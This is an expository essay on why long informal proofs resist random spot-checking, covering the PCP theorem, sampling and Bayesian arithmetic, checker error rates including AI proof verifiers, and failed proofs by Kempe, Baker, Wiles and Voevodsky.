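# Why informal arguments resist spot-checking

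## What spot-checking means and when it works for proofs

Spot-checking means judging a whole by examining a small, usually random, sample of its parts. An auditor, for example, might check twenty of a company's four thousand invoices. This often works well enough for accounts, because careless bookkeeping tends to leave mistakes throughout the books. It works less well for arguments, because a single error can keep a long argument from establishing its conclusion, and a reader who samples a few places will probably miss that error.

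Sampling does work for some proofs, though. In 1992, computer scientists showed that a proof of the right kind can be written so that checking a handful of randomly chosen symbols exposes a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is. This result, the PCP theorem, is a useful standard for looser spot-checks, and it depends on a few distinctions between kinds of argument.

### Steps, arguments, proofs and verifiers

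A step is one inference in an argument, from premises (stated or assumed) to a new claim. "Every multiple of 4 is even, and 12 is a multiple of 4, so 12 is even" is a single step.

An informal argument is an argument in natural language whose rules of inference nobody has written out. Editorials, legal briefs and ordinary published mathematical proofs are all informal arguments. The mathematician Hales points out in *Formal Proof* that such proofs omit routine steps and assume an enormous amount of context. One of his examples is Euclid's first proposition, which constructs an equilateral triangle on a given line. Euclid draws two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and takes a point where they cross as the third corner, but his axioms don't guarantee that the circles cross.

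A formal proof is a proof in a fixed symbolic language in which a machine can check each step against a finite list of rules. Hales gives the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is short for S(0) and 2 is short for S(1). Two rules define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Then

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

Each equals sign applies one definition or one rule, and a program can confirm all four without understanding numbers. The list of rules can be short. HOL Light, a proof-checking system that Hales describes, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. But the proofs get long, so people leave the checking to computers.

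A theorem can have both a formal proof that a computer can check and a written proof that no one yet understands. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimization problems. The proof came with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean, but Aaronson (2026) remarked in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the written version.

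A verifier is a person or program that receives a claim with a purported proof and answers "accept" or "reject". Suppose the claim is that three colours are enough to colour the points of a certain network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A proof is a colouring, and the verifier compares the two ends of every line. Computer scientists require a verifier to be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the claim. NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a proof that a fast verifier accepts, and no false claim has one. Arora and Barak note in *Computational Complexity* that the question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most k symbols?" also belongs to NP, so theorems about NP apply to mathematical proofs in general.

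A verifier who checks only one random line of the network may be very unlikely to catch a false claim. Suppose four points are each joined to the other three. With three colours, two of the four points must match, so at least one of the six lines is bad, and a cheat can keep it to exactly one. Adding a long chain of extra points with alternating colours can bring the network to 10,000 lines. The claim is still false, but only one line is bad, so the verifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives the same example with logical formulas, where a verifier who tests one random clause out of n may have only about a 1/n chance of catching a false claim.

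### The PCP theorem

According to the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proofs for every problem in NP can be written so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits, at random places. The verifier accepts every correct proof and, when the claim is false, rejects at least half the time, whatever proof it is given. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but only polynomially longer. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* compares this to checking a restaurant bill for a million diners. Normally the only way to check the total is to add up every line, but the bill can be reformatted so that a few queries are enough.

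Arora, Lund and colleagues (1992), in *Proof Verification and Hardness of Approximation Problems*, presented the theorem at a conference in October 1992. The exact statement is

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)].

The right-hand side is the class of problems that have a fast verifier using O(log n) random bits and O(1) queries, with two properties:

- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
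- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

Here n is the length of the claim in bits, for instance the length of a list of the network's points and lines. When the claim is that a statement has a formal proof of at most k symbols, Arora and Barak write k as a string of k ones. So n is at least k, and a theorem that needs a long proof counts as a long claim.

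The random bits are the coin tosses that decide where the verifier looks. O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. Twenty tosses are enough to pick one place out of about a million, so picking one place in a text of polynomial length takes a logarithmic number of tosses. A query reads one bit of the proof, and O(1) means that the number of queries has a fixed limit, the same for a proof of one page and a proof of a million pages. The journal version of *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, by Arora, Lund and colleagues, counts only bits of the proof as queries. The verifier reads the claim itself in full.

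According to Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a verifier that reads only three bits of a proof can reject a false claim with probability as close to one half as anyone likes. Repeating the check with new random choices makes it more reliable. A false claim survives ten independent runs with probability about 1/1024, and twenty with probability about one in a million. A correct proof passes every time, no matter how many runs there are.

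Rewriting a proof so that it can be spot-checked also lengthens it much less than it once did. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives an "optimistic estimate" of about n^(10^6) for the size of one celebrated construction, where n is the length of the classical proof. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) puts the best constant-query constructions at s times a power of log s, where s is roughly the size of the computation that checks the ordinary proof. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives full pseudocode for a verifier in about a page, assuming finite-field arithmetic. The theorem makes sampling safe, and their proof of it has been checked in full in Lean.

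"Every purported proof" includes even a text written by a clever opponent who knows exactly how the verifier works and wants to fool it. The opponent has to commit to the text before the verifier tosses its coins, since anyone who knew which bits the verifier was going to read could put the right values there and rubbish everywhere else.

The guarantee also covers only false claims. If a claim is true but the proof offered for it is wrong, the basic definition allows the verifier to accept that proof nearly always. *Smooth and Strong PCPs* (Paradise, 2019) studies "strong" PCPs, which reject a wrong proof of a true claim with probability proportional to the fraction of bits on which it differs from the nearest correct proof, and shows that every problem in NP has such PCPs with a constant number of queries. The basic version is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is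 true. But people who check an argument often want to know whether that particular argument establishes its conclusion, and for that they would need something like the strong version. Even the strong version would usually accept a proof with one wrong bit in a million.

### How one error spreads

PCPs use an error-spreading encoding, which rewrites a proof so that one error in the original disturbs a large fraction of the rewritten text. The theorem seems impossible if one pictures the error as staying in one place.

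Take the 8 bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. Choose any subset of the eight positions and count the ones in it. The parity of the subset is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Eight positions have 2^8 = 256 subsets, including the empty one, so writing out every parity turns 8 bits into 256. Now change the third bit from 1 to 0. A few of the 256 entries look like this:

| Positions in the subset | Parity before | Parity after |
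|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| all eight | 0 | 1 |

A parity changes exactly when its subset contains position 3. Each of the other seven positions can be in or out, so there are 2^7 = 128 such subsets, and 128 of the 256 parities change. Someone who compares one random parity with its old value therefore notices the change half the time, while comparing one random bit of the original eight would reveal it one time in eight.

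Changing several bits at once also changes 128 of the 256 parities. We can pick one of the changed positions, say position 3 again, and pair off the subsets so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they contain it. One subset in each pair then contains an odd number of changed positions and the other an even number, so only the first subset's parity changes. Arora and Barak call this the random subsum principle, and the table of all parities is known as the Walsh–Hadamard code.

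This example shows the idea but is not itself a PCP, because it compares a damaged table with a good one. A real verifier has only a table from a stranger, which might not hold the parities of any 8 bits. Arora and Barak handle this with a consistency test. The verifier chooses two subsets at random and forms a third from the positions that lie in exactly one of the two. In an honest table, the third subset's parity is always the sum of the other two, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The test takes three queries, and a table that passes it with probability 99 percent must agree with some honest table on at least 99 percent of its entries.

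Even a correctly built table can encode 8 bits that prove nothing. In Arora and Barak's construction, the claim is that a system of equations has a solution, and the bits are supposed to be that solution. Wrong bits might fail only one equation out of thousands, so instead of sampling equations, the verifier adds up a random selection of them and tests the sum. If even one equation fails, the sum fails for at least half of all selections, by the same counting as before. The proof includes a second table, with parities of products of pairs of bits, so the verifier can test the whole sum with a few queries. I think the random sum is the most important step for spot-checking, because it turns a fault in one equation into a failure in at least half of the possible tests.

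The parity table grows too quickly with the length of its input. It turns 8 bits into 256, but it would turn 300 bits into more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The full theorem therefore needs more compact encodings. Amireddy and colleagues use polynomials, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point of a large enough finite field.

### The two conditions

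The guarantee holds only if the claim is stated formally and the proof is written in the special encoding. The verifier uses the formal claim to compute which bits to read and which answers to accept, and the encoding ensures that a false claim produces errors nearly everywhere in the proof. An author who has a formal proof can produce the encoded version mechanically. The reader doesn't need to trust the author to have done this properly, because the soundness condition covers any text the author supplies.

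A formal proof can still resist spot-checking. If it is written line by line, it can break the rules on just one line in a million, and a reader who samples lines will probably miss the error. A machine can check such a proof, but it has to check every line. Prose is usually neither formal nor encoded for spot-checking, because nobody has defined its claims and rules precisely enough to encode them.

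The old schoolroom proof that 2 = 1 shows how a random sample of lines can miss the one error that invalidates a proof. Let a and b be equal and not zero. Multiply both sides of a = b by a to get a² = ab. Subtract b² from both sides and factor to get (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Divide by a − b to get a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. Every step is correct except the division by a − b, which is a division by zero. Adding a thousand lines of correct algebra would not repair the proof, but it would make a random sample of the same size less likely to include the error.

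## The odds of finding one bad step by sampling

The false proof that 2 = 1 has only a few steps, so a reader who checks one at random has a fair chance of picking the division by zero. If an argument has a thousand steps and one error, a random check has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Each additional check improves the odds only slightly.

### Counting the samples that miss

Suppose an argument has n steps, f of them flawed, and a reader picks k different steps at random and judges each one correctly. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The reader is equally likely to draw any of the C(n, k) possible samples. A sample misses every flaw when all k of its steps come from the n − f sound ones, and there are C(n − f, k) samples like that. So the probability of finding at least one flaw is

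1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k).

For example, if one of five steps is flawed, six of the ten possible pairs of steps leave it out, so a reader who checks two steps at random finds the flaw 4 times in 10. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, apply the same formula to election audits, with precincts in place of steps.

When f = 1, the formula reduces to k/n, the fraction of steps that the reader checks. In an argument of 1,000 steps, checking 20 finds the flaw 2% of the time. A reader who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to check 950.

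Checking 20 random steps of an ordinary argument about 1,000 steps long misses a lone flaw 98% of the time, whereas 20 runs of a PCP verifier all accept a false claim at most about once in a million times.

More flaws make the sampler's job easier. Aslam and colleagues list how many items out of 500 an auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one:

| Bad items among 500 | Checks needed |
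|---|---|
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 388 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 50 | 28 |
| 100 | 14 |

Long arguments may often belong near the top of this table. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected. The papers contained 109 known errors, about one each. The true number may be higher, since the count includes only errors the authors disclosed.

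In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems and marked 780 of them (42%) wrong. At that rate, a small sample would nearly always include a step marked wrong. But the graders also marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, and a spot-checker who takes each step's premises as given may see nothing wrong with such a step. In the schoolroom proof, for example, "2 = 1" follows from "2b = b" when b is not zero. For a sampler, f counts only the steps that fail on their own, so it can equal 1 even when every line after the flaw is false.

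### What a clean sample does to belief

A fatal flaw is an error that leaves the conclusion unproved and that no small local change repairs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a 1,000-step argument contains exactly one fatal flaw, and a 70% chance that it contains none. The reader checks 50 random steps and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always gives this result, and a flawed one gives it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw is now

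(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.289,

or about 29%. Fifty checks have moved the reader by one percentage point. Getting down to 5% would take 878 clean checks. If each check instead had an independent one-half chance of exposing the flaw, twenty clean ones would bring the 30% below one in two million.

Fifty good steps are also evidence that the author is careful, which makes errors in the unread steps less likely, but by less than one might expect. Suppose a careless author gets 3% of steps wrong and a careful one gets 0.1% wrong, with errors independent, and the reader thinks either is equally likely to have written the argument. Before any checking, the chance of at least one error in the 1,000 steps is about 82%. After 50 clean checks, the chance that the author is careless falls from 50% to 19%, but the chance of an error somewhere in the argument falls only to 69%, because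 even the careful author makes about one error per thousand steps. Spot-checks may feel more convincing than they are because the reader learns much more from them about the author than about the argument.

If the reader knows the author's error rate and the errors are independent, clean checks give no information about the unread steps. For the careful author, 20 clean checks lower the chance of an error from 63.2% to 62.5%, and only because 20 fewer steps could contain one.

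### Checkers who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reader notices every flaw in the steps they examine. Real checkers notice a flaw in a step they examine with some probability s, called their sensitivity. They also raise false alarms, which are objections to correct steps. A checker who examines a random sample of k steps out of n finds a lone flaw with probability s × k/n.

Suppose an argument has 400 steps, one of them flawed, and a checker catches a flawed step 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound step 2% of the time. Checking 20 random steps finds the flaw 4% of the time. Checking all 400 finds it 80% of the time, but also produces about eight false objections.

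Somebody then has to sort through the objections. If 30% of such arguments contain a flaw, only about 3 objections in 100 are real. Readers raise no objections to a correct 400-step argument only about once in 3,200 readings.

An 80% sensitivity isn't especially pessimistic. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons, looking for eight types of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones.

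AI checkers face the same trade-off. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models in 2025. The best, GPT-5, scored 86.5% on individual steps, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. Its score fell to 70.6% when it had to identify the first error in a solution or mark the solution as error-free. Weaker models marked nearly every step correct, so they raised few false alarms but caught almost no errors.

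Checking a proof repeatedly catches more wrong steps but also raises more false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, eight times on the same solutions and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but each extra run could only add objections, including false ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find errors led models to reject as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a checker would reject about the same share of correct 23-step proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), by contrast, the models' main weakness was accepting plausible but invalid proofs.

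Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, works out how quickly small mistakes add up for someone who assesses every step. Suppose the chance of misjudging any one step is 1%, independently of the rest. The chance of judging all n steps correctly is then 0.99^n:

| Steps | Chance of judging every step correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 37% |
| 200 | under 14% |
| 400 | under 2% |

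A lower error rate only delays the decline in a proof's chance of being correct. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) notes that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Avigad presents the figures as a puzzle, since mathematicians plainly do better, and answers it by looking at how they make their proofs robust.

Avigad's reader checks all 400 steps, so greater care helps. At one mistake per 100,000 steps, the reader has a 99.6% chance of judging every step correctly. But a spot-checker who reads only 20 randomly chosen steps will miss a lone flaw 95% of the time, even if they never misjudge a step they read.

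The table also counts every kind of misjudgment, including objections to correct steps. If an argument has exactly one flaw and a reader notices flaws 99% of the time, the reader has a 1% chance of missing it in a full reading, however long the argument is. If the reader instead checks a fixed number of steps, doubling the argument's length halves the chance of finding the flaw.

### When a sample is enough

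Sampling works well for judging average quality. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a few random items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the results. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, by the US standards agency NIST, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

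NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that tests 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The plan accepts 99.8% of batches with 1% defective items, about half of those with 7%, and 11.5% of those with 12%. That may suit a buyer who can tolerate a few defects. But a thousand-step argument with 1% bad steps contains ten errors, and this plan would almost always accept it.

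The number of checks depends on how many bad items the auditor needs to rule out. In *Planning*, a chapter on audit sampling, an auditor must check 94 of 1,000 items to have a 95% chance of noticing that 30 are bad. Auditors may also report their findings in the form used by *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, "no more than 10 defectives" among 1,000 items, with 95% confidence. By the formula above, 238 clean checks justify that statement. Such a limit is useful for an inventory, but not reassuring for a conjunctive argument, one whose conclusion has support only if every step holds.

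Some conclusions still hold when a few of the steps supporting them fail. Aslam and colleagues consider a candidate who wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size. They assume that a cheat wouldn't dare change more than 20% of the votes in any one precinct. Stealing the election would then take at least 10 corrupted precincts, and an audit of 103 random precincts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They say auditors would have to test every precinct to find out whether any fraud occurred at all.

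An argument can also be built so that it fails only if many of its parts are wrong. Suppose a biologist concludes from counts at 500 sites that a bird species is in decline, and the conclusion would stand unless at least 100 of the counts were wrong. Fourteen random checks would then have a 95% chance of exposing a failure that large. Stable arguments have a related tolerance, because their conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. But the biologist's conclusion tolerates errors only in the counts. If the biologist used the wrong formula to combine them, checking more sites wouldn't reveal it.

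Military buyers have special rules for critical defects, where a single one is likely to endanger people or to stop something like a ship or a missile from doing its job. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the buyer can require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects. A later standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, normally requires automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing process for each critical characteristic, and uses sampling only to verify that the screening works. A fatal flaw in a conjunctive argument is much like a critical defect, but there may be no automated way to screen for it.

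### Checking the suspicious steps first

Good readers check the steps that look suspicious, such as a lemma that seems too strong or a sentence that begins with "clearly". This can make them much more likely to find a bad step than if they chose steps at random.

Suppose 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps look suspicious, and that a fatal flaw, if there is one, has an 80% chance of being among them. Checking 50 of the suspicious steps finds the flaw 40% of the time, eight times as often as checking 50 random steps. Checking all 100 finds it 80% of the time, and if they all pass, a reader who started with a 30% belief that the argument had a fatal flaw can lower it to about 8%. To reach a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the reader has to check another 675 of the 900 ordinary steps. The total of 775 is fewer than the 950 that random sampling would require, but too many to count as a spot-check.

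The benefit also depends heavily on that 80%, which readers rarely know. The table shows what happens when a reader checks all 100 suspicious steps perfectly, starting from a 30% belief in a flaw:

| Chance that the flaw looks suspicious | Chance of finding it | Belief in a flaw if all 100 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 2% | 2% | 30% |

At 10%, choosing steps by suspicion is no better than choosing them at random, and at 2% it is worse, because it leads the reader away from the steps where the flaw probably is.

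Missing reasoning may be hard to target, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. *ProofVerifier* (2026) sorted 97 flawed proofs by type of error, and 56.7% of them had incomplete logic. An AI checker rejected 42.7% of those before special training and 56.8% after it. A correct opening can also mislead a reader. The AI solutions that Pandit and colleagues studied tended to begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a reader who checked only the opening closely would often miss the error.

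Having many readers helps less if they all have the same suspicions. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* studies the search for one offender in a large population. If the searcher can cross people off a list, the best plan is to check them in order of suspicion. At a checkpoint, where officers may stop the same person repeatedly, choosing people in proportion to suspicion takes as many checks on average as choosing them uniformly, because officers keep stopping the same few innocent people. The best checkpoint rule is to choose people in proportion to the square root of suspicion, so someone nine times as suspicious is checked three times as often.

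Readers who don't tell each other what they have checked face much the same problem as the checkpoint officers. In the 80% example, a single reader who checks the steps in order of suspicion needs about 150 checks on average to reach the flaw. Uncoordinated readers need about 1,000 between them if they choose steps uniformly or in proportion to suspicion, and 500 if they use the square-root rule.

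An author who wants to deceive can learn what readers find suspicious and put the flaw somewhere else. Aslam and colleagues address a similar problem in election audits, where a losing candidate may choose some of the precincts to audit. Because the candidate might pick only clean precincts, they assume those choices won't find fraud and still draw a full random sample from the rest. They also recommend examining any precinct with surprising results. If a reader of the 1,000-step argument checked all 100 suspicious steps and found no flaw, one could still be hidden among the other 900. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reader would need to check 855 of those steps at random.

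## Mathematical proofs that failed at one step

To catch an error by sampling, a reader has to pick the flawed step and recognise what is wrong with it. Two failed proofs suggest that recognising the error can be harder than picking the right step. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem and Noel Baker's 1970 proof in complex dynamics were both short, and each had one bad step. A reader who checked three random steps of either proof would have had at least a one in four chance of picking the bad one. Yet Kempe's error went unnoticed for 11 years and Baker's for 46, even though experts studied both proofs and some reused Baker's.

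### Fatal flaws and repairable slips

Some errors in a proof are repairable slips rather than fatal flaws, meaning that a competent reader can fix them without changing the rest of the argument. For example, Euclid assumed without proof that his two circles cross, but an extra axiom can supply this and leave the rest of his construction unchanged. *Mathematical proof between generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) describes two common kinds of slip: a missing step that someone can insert, and an overlooked special case that can be handled the same way as the other cases.

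A proof can contain many mistakes even when its main argument is sound. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who once gave a colleague a draft in which every statement had something wrong with it. She corrected them all, and the paper was published. Rota also tells of Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She fixed every paper except one, a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis.

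Spot-checking would make Rota's draft, whose results could be saved, look worse than a long proof with a single fatal flaw. Any sample from the draft would have turned up errors, while a small sample from the proof would probably miss the flaw.

It can also take years to find out which kind of error a proof contains. Kempe's and Baker's errors both looked at first like missing cases that someone might be able to add.

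A list of famous failures cannot show how often proofs fail, because it leaves out correct proofs, errors that authors quietly fixed and errors that nobody has found. It may also overrepresent false theorems, because a counterexample can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one. Even so, among the anecdotes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, bad proofs of true claims far outnumber false claims.

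### Kempe's two colour swaps

The four-colour theorem is the claim that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kempe, a London barrister, published his proof in 1879. In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka reconstructs the proof as an induction on the number of countries.

Every map has at least one country, X, with five or fewer neighbours. Removing X leaves a smaller map, which we assume needs at most four colours. When X is put back, it can have the fourth colour if its neighbours use only three. If they use all four, some of them have to change colour to free one for X.

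Kempe did this by starting from a red country and collecting every country reachable from it through only red and green countries. He then swapped red and green throughout this region. The colouring is still valid because every country bordering the region is blue or yellow.

The proof correctly handles a country X with four neighbours, A, B, C and D, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If A and C are in different red-green regions, swapping the colours in A's region turns A green and frees red for X. If they are in the same region, a chain of red and green countries joins A to C and, together with X, forms a ring that separates B from D. B and D must then be in different blue-yellow regions, so swapping the colours in B's region turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

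The trouble comes when X has five neighbours. In the hard case they have these colours, in order around X:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| What Kempe expected | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

A red-yellow chain joins A to C, and a red-green chain joins A to D. The first chain cuts B off from D, so Kempe could swap blue and green in B's region without changing D. The second cuts E off from C, so he could swap blue and yellow in E's region without changing C. Each swap is valid on its own. Kempe then made both, which should have left blue free for X.

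Each swap works by itself, but doing both can fail. The two chains may cross at a red country, and then B's and E's regions can touch. A green country in B's region may border a yellow country in E's region, and the swaps turn both blue.

Making the swaps one after the other doesn't solve the problem. As Percy Heawood wrote in 1890, "Either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail." The first swap turns that green country blue, so it joins E's blue-yellow region. The enlarged region may reach C. If it does, the second swap turns E yellow but C blue, so X still has a blue neighbour.

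Heawood found the flaw by drawing a map on which Kempe's method fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, as *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out, so the map refuted the proof but left the theorem open. Kempe tried to repair the argument and couldn't. But according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough.

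Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer check of 1,834 configurations. Their proof also had errors, but unlike Kempe's, these were not fatal. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes them as relatively minor, and Appel and Haken corrected them in a 1989 book.

Kempe's argument has about a dozen steps when written out like this, and only the last swap is wrong. A reader who checked three steps at random would have picked the faulty one about a quarter of the time, and even then might not have seen the problem. Sipka notes that Kempe's paper is almost all prose and that its 16 diagrams are mostly simple illustrations of his terms. None shows the argument applied to a complicated map.

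Trying a few examples might not have exposed the error either. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned Kempe's method into a computer program that colours the countries one at a time. The method never fails on maps with eight or fewer countries. Five groups each wrote their own version and ran it on five maps known to cause trouble, using hundreds of thousands of numberings of the countries. Depending on the map and the version, the method failed on between about 0.02% and 14% of the numberings, and on Heawood's map the range was 0.4% to 7%. So even a reader who coloured one of these maps in a random order would usually have seen Kempe's method succeed.

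### Baker's quadrilateral

Baker claimed to have proved that an entire function that is not a polynomial, such as e^z, cannot have two separate completely invariant regions. An entire function is a function of complex numbers, which can be pictured as points in a plane, that is smooth at every point of the plane in the sense used in complex analysis. A region is completely invariant if its preimage, the set of all points that the function sends into it, is the region itself.

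Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, explain how the three-page proof works. Baker supposed that there were two separate regions, G and H, with no holes, and that the preimage of each was in one piece. He then tried to derive a contradiction:

1. Choose a point in G and a point in H, and join them with a straight segment.
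2. The function sends many different points to the same value, so the segment's preimage contains many curves that each map onto the whole segment. Choose two of them.
3. Both curves have one end in the preimage of G. That preimage is in one piece, so a path inside it joins the two ends. A second path joins the other two ends inside the preimage of H.
4. After some trimming, the two curves and the two paths enclose a four-sided shape.
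5. The function sends two sides of the shape into the segment, one side into G and one into H. Since G and H have no holes, the curve in G can't surround the chosen point in H, and the curve in H can't surround the chosen point in G.
6. The image of the shape must therefore stretch to infinity.
7. But an entire function always sends a bounded shape to a bounded one, which is a contradiction.

Step 6 is wrong because H can curl around the chosen point in G and cross the segment a second time, as Julien Duval noticed in 2016. The image of the four-sided shape can then stay bounded, so there is no contradiction. A reader who pictures G and H as two round blobs would miss this.

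Domínguez and Sienra (2018), in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components*, tried to save the theorem by supplying the missing case. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that a repair of this kind can't work. For the function e^z + z, they constructed infinitely many separate regions without holes, each with a connected preimage. They did this by repeatedly extending the regions with thin "snakes" that wind around one another.

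Baker's argument uses only the shapes of the regions and their preimages. A repaired version that used only these would also rule out the regions that Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith constructed, so a correct proof would have to use what happens when the function is applied repeatedly. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith rejected Domínguez and Sienra's proof because it makes no essential use of repeated application.

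Baker's original claim was still open in July 2024, when *Sum of the exponential and a polynomial* called it a conjecture. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith had proved it under various extra conditions.

One of the seven steps in this outline is wrong, so a reader who checked two at random would have had a 29% chance of picking it. Recognising the error was much harder. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith found the same flaw in five later papers, one by Baker himself and four by others who presumably knew the argument well enough to adapt it.

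If each of those four papers had an independent 80% chance of exposing the flaw, all four would miss it only about once in 625 times. Baker's proof is famous because so many people missed its flaw, so we can't use it to estimate how good mathematicians are at finding errors. Still, I suspect the authors shared a blind spot, perhaps because they were all picturing the same simple regions. This would be a correlated failure, in which different checkers tend to miss the same errors.

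### Wiles's gap

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. By the late 1980s, mathematicians had shown that any solution would give rise to an elliptic curve that is not "modular". An elliptic curve is a type of curve defined by a cubic equation, and it is modular if it corresponds to one of the highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Andrew Wiles set out to prove that all elliptic curves of the relevant type are modular, which would mean that no solution exists.

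Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, in three lectures in Cambridge. Granville, who was at the conference, recalls in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that the experts found the plan believable. Each step either looked possible with existing methods or came with a sketch of how to do it.

At one step of his proof, Wiles needed to show that a certain finite group, called a Selmer group, was not too large. He tried to do this with an Euler system, a linked family of algebraic objects that can limit the size of such a group. But he hadn't constructed all of the Euler system he needed, so he had no limit on the group's size and therefore no proof of the theorem.

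Nick Katz, one of the referees, found the gap that August when he asked Wiles to explain a passage. Katz had heard Wiles lecture on this part of the proof earlier in the year and hadn't noticed anything wrong. The manuscript was about 200 pages long. If the gap was visible on only one page, a referee who read ten random pages would have had a 5% chance of seeing it. Even then, the referee would have needed to know the subject well enough to tell a missing construction from one that Wiles had described briefly.

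Wiles first tried small changes, then larger ones with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he gave up on the Euler system and found the limit he needed by returning to an approach he had dropped years earlier. The completed proof appeared in 1995.

The gap falls between the two categories. Most of the 1993 argument survived, as it would after a repairable slip. But Wiles, one of the world's best number theorists, took more than a year to replace the missing part, with help, so a competent reader could hardly have filled it in. The flaw was fatal to his 1993 claim to have proved the theorem.

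### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found serious errors in two of his own papers. One was an early 1990s paper on presheaves with transfers. Such a presheaf assigns a group to each of a large class of shapes defined by polynomial equations. It also gives ways to carry elements of these groups from one shape to another, even along maps that send one point to several.

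Voevodsky lectured on this work in 1999 and 2000 while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked each step. Voevodsky realised only then that a key lemma was false as he had stated it. Other mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work for years without noticing the error. He then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications.

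Voevodsky's other error was in a 1991 paper with Mikhail Kapranov. They claimed that a kind of algebraic structure could describe any space, if one ignores stretching and bending. These structures record the points of a space, the paths between points, the ways of deforming one path into another, and so on. They used a strict version, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly. In 1998 Carlos Simpson showed that no strict structure could properly describe even the surface of an ordinary ball, so the theorem was false.

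But Simpson couldn't say which step of the original proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced themselves it didn't apply, so Voevodsky thought Simpson might have made the mistake. Granville reports that Voevodsky took 15 years to accept that the theorem was false, partly because he wanted to understand where his intuition had misled him.

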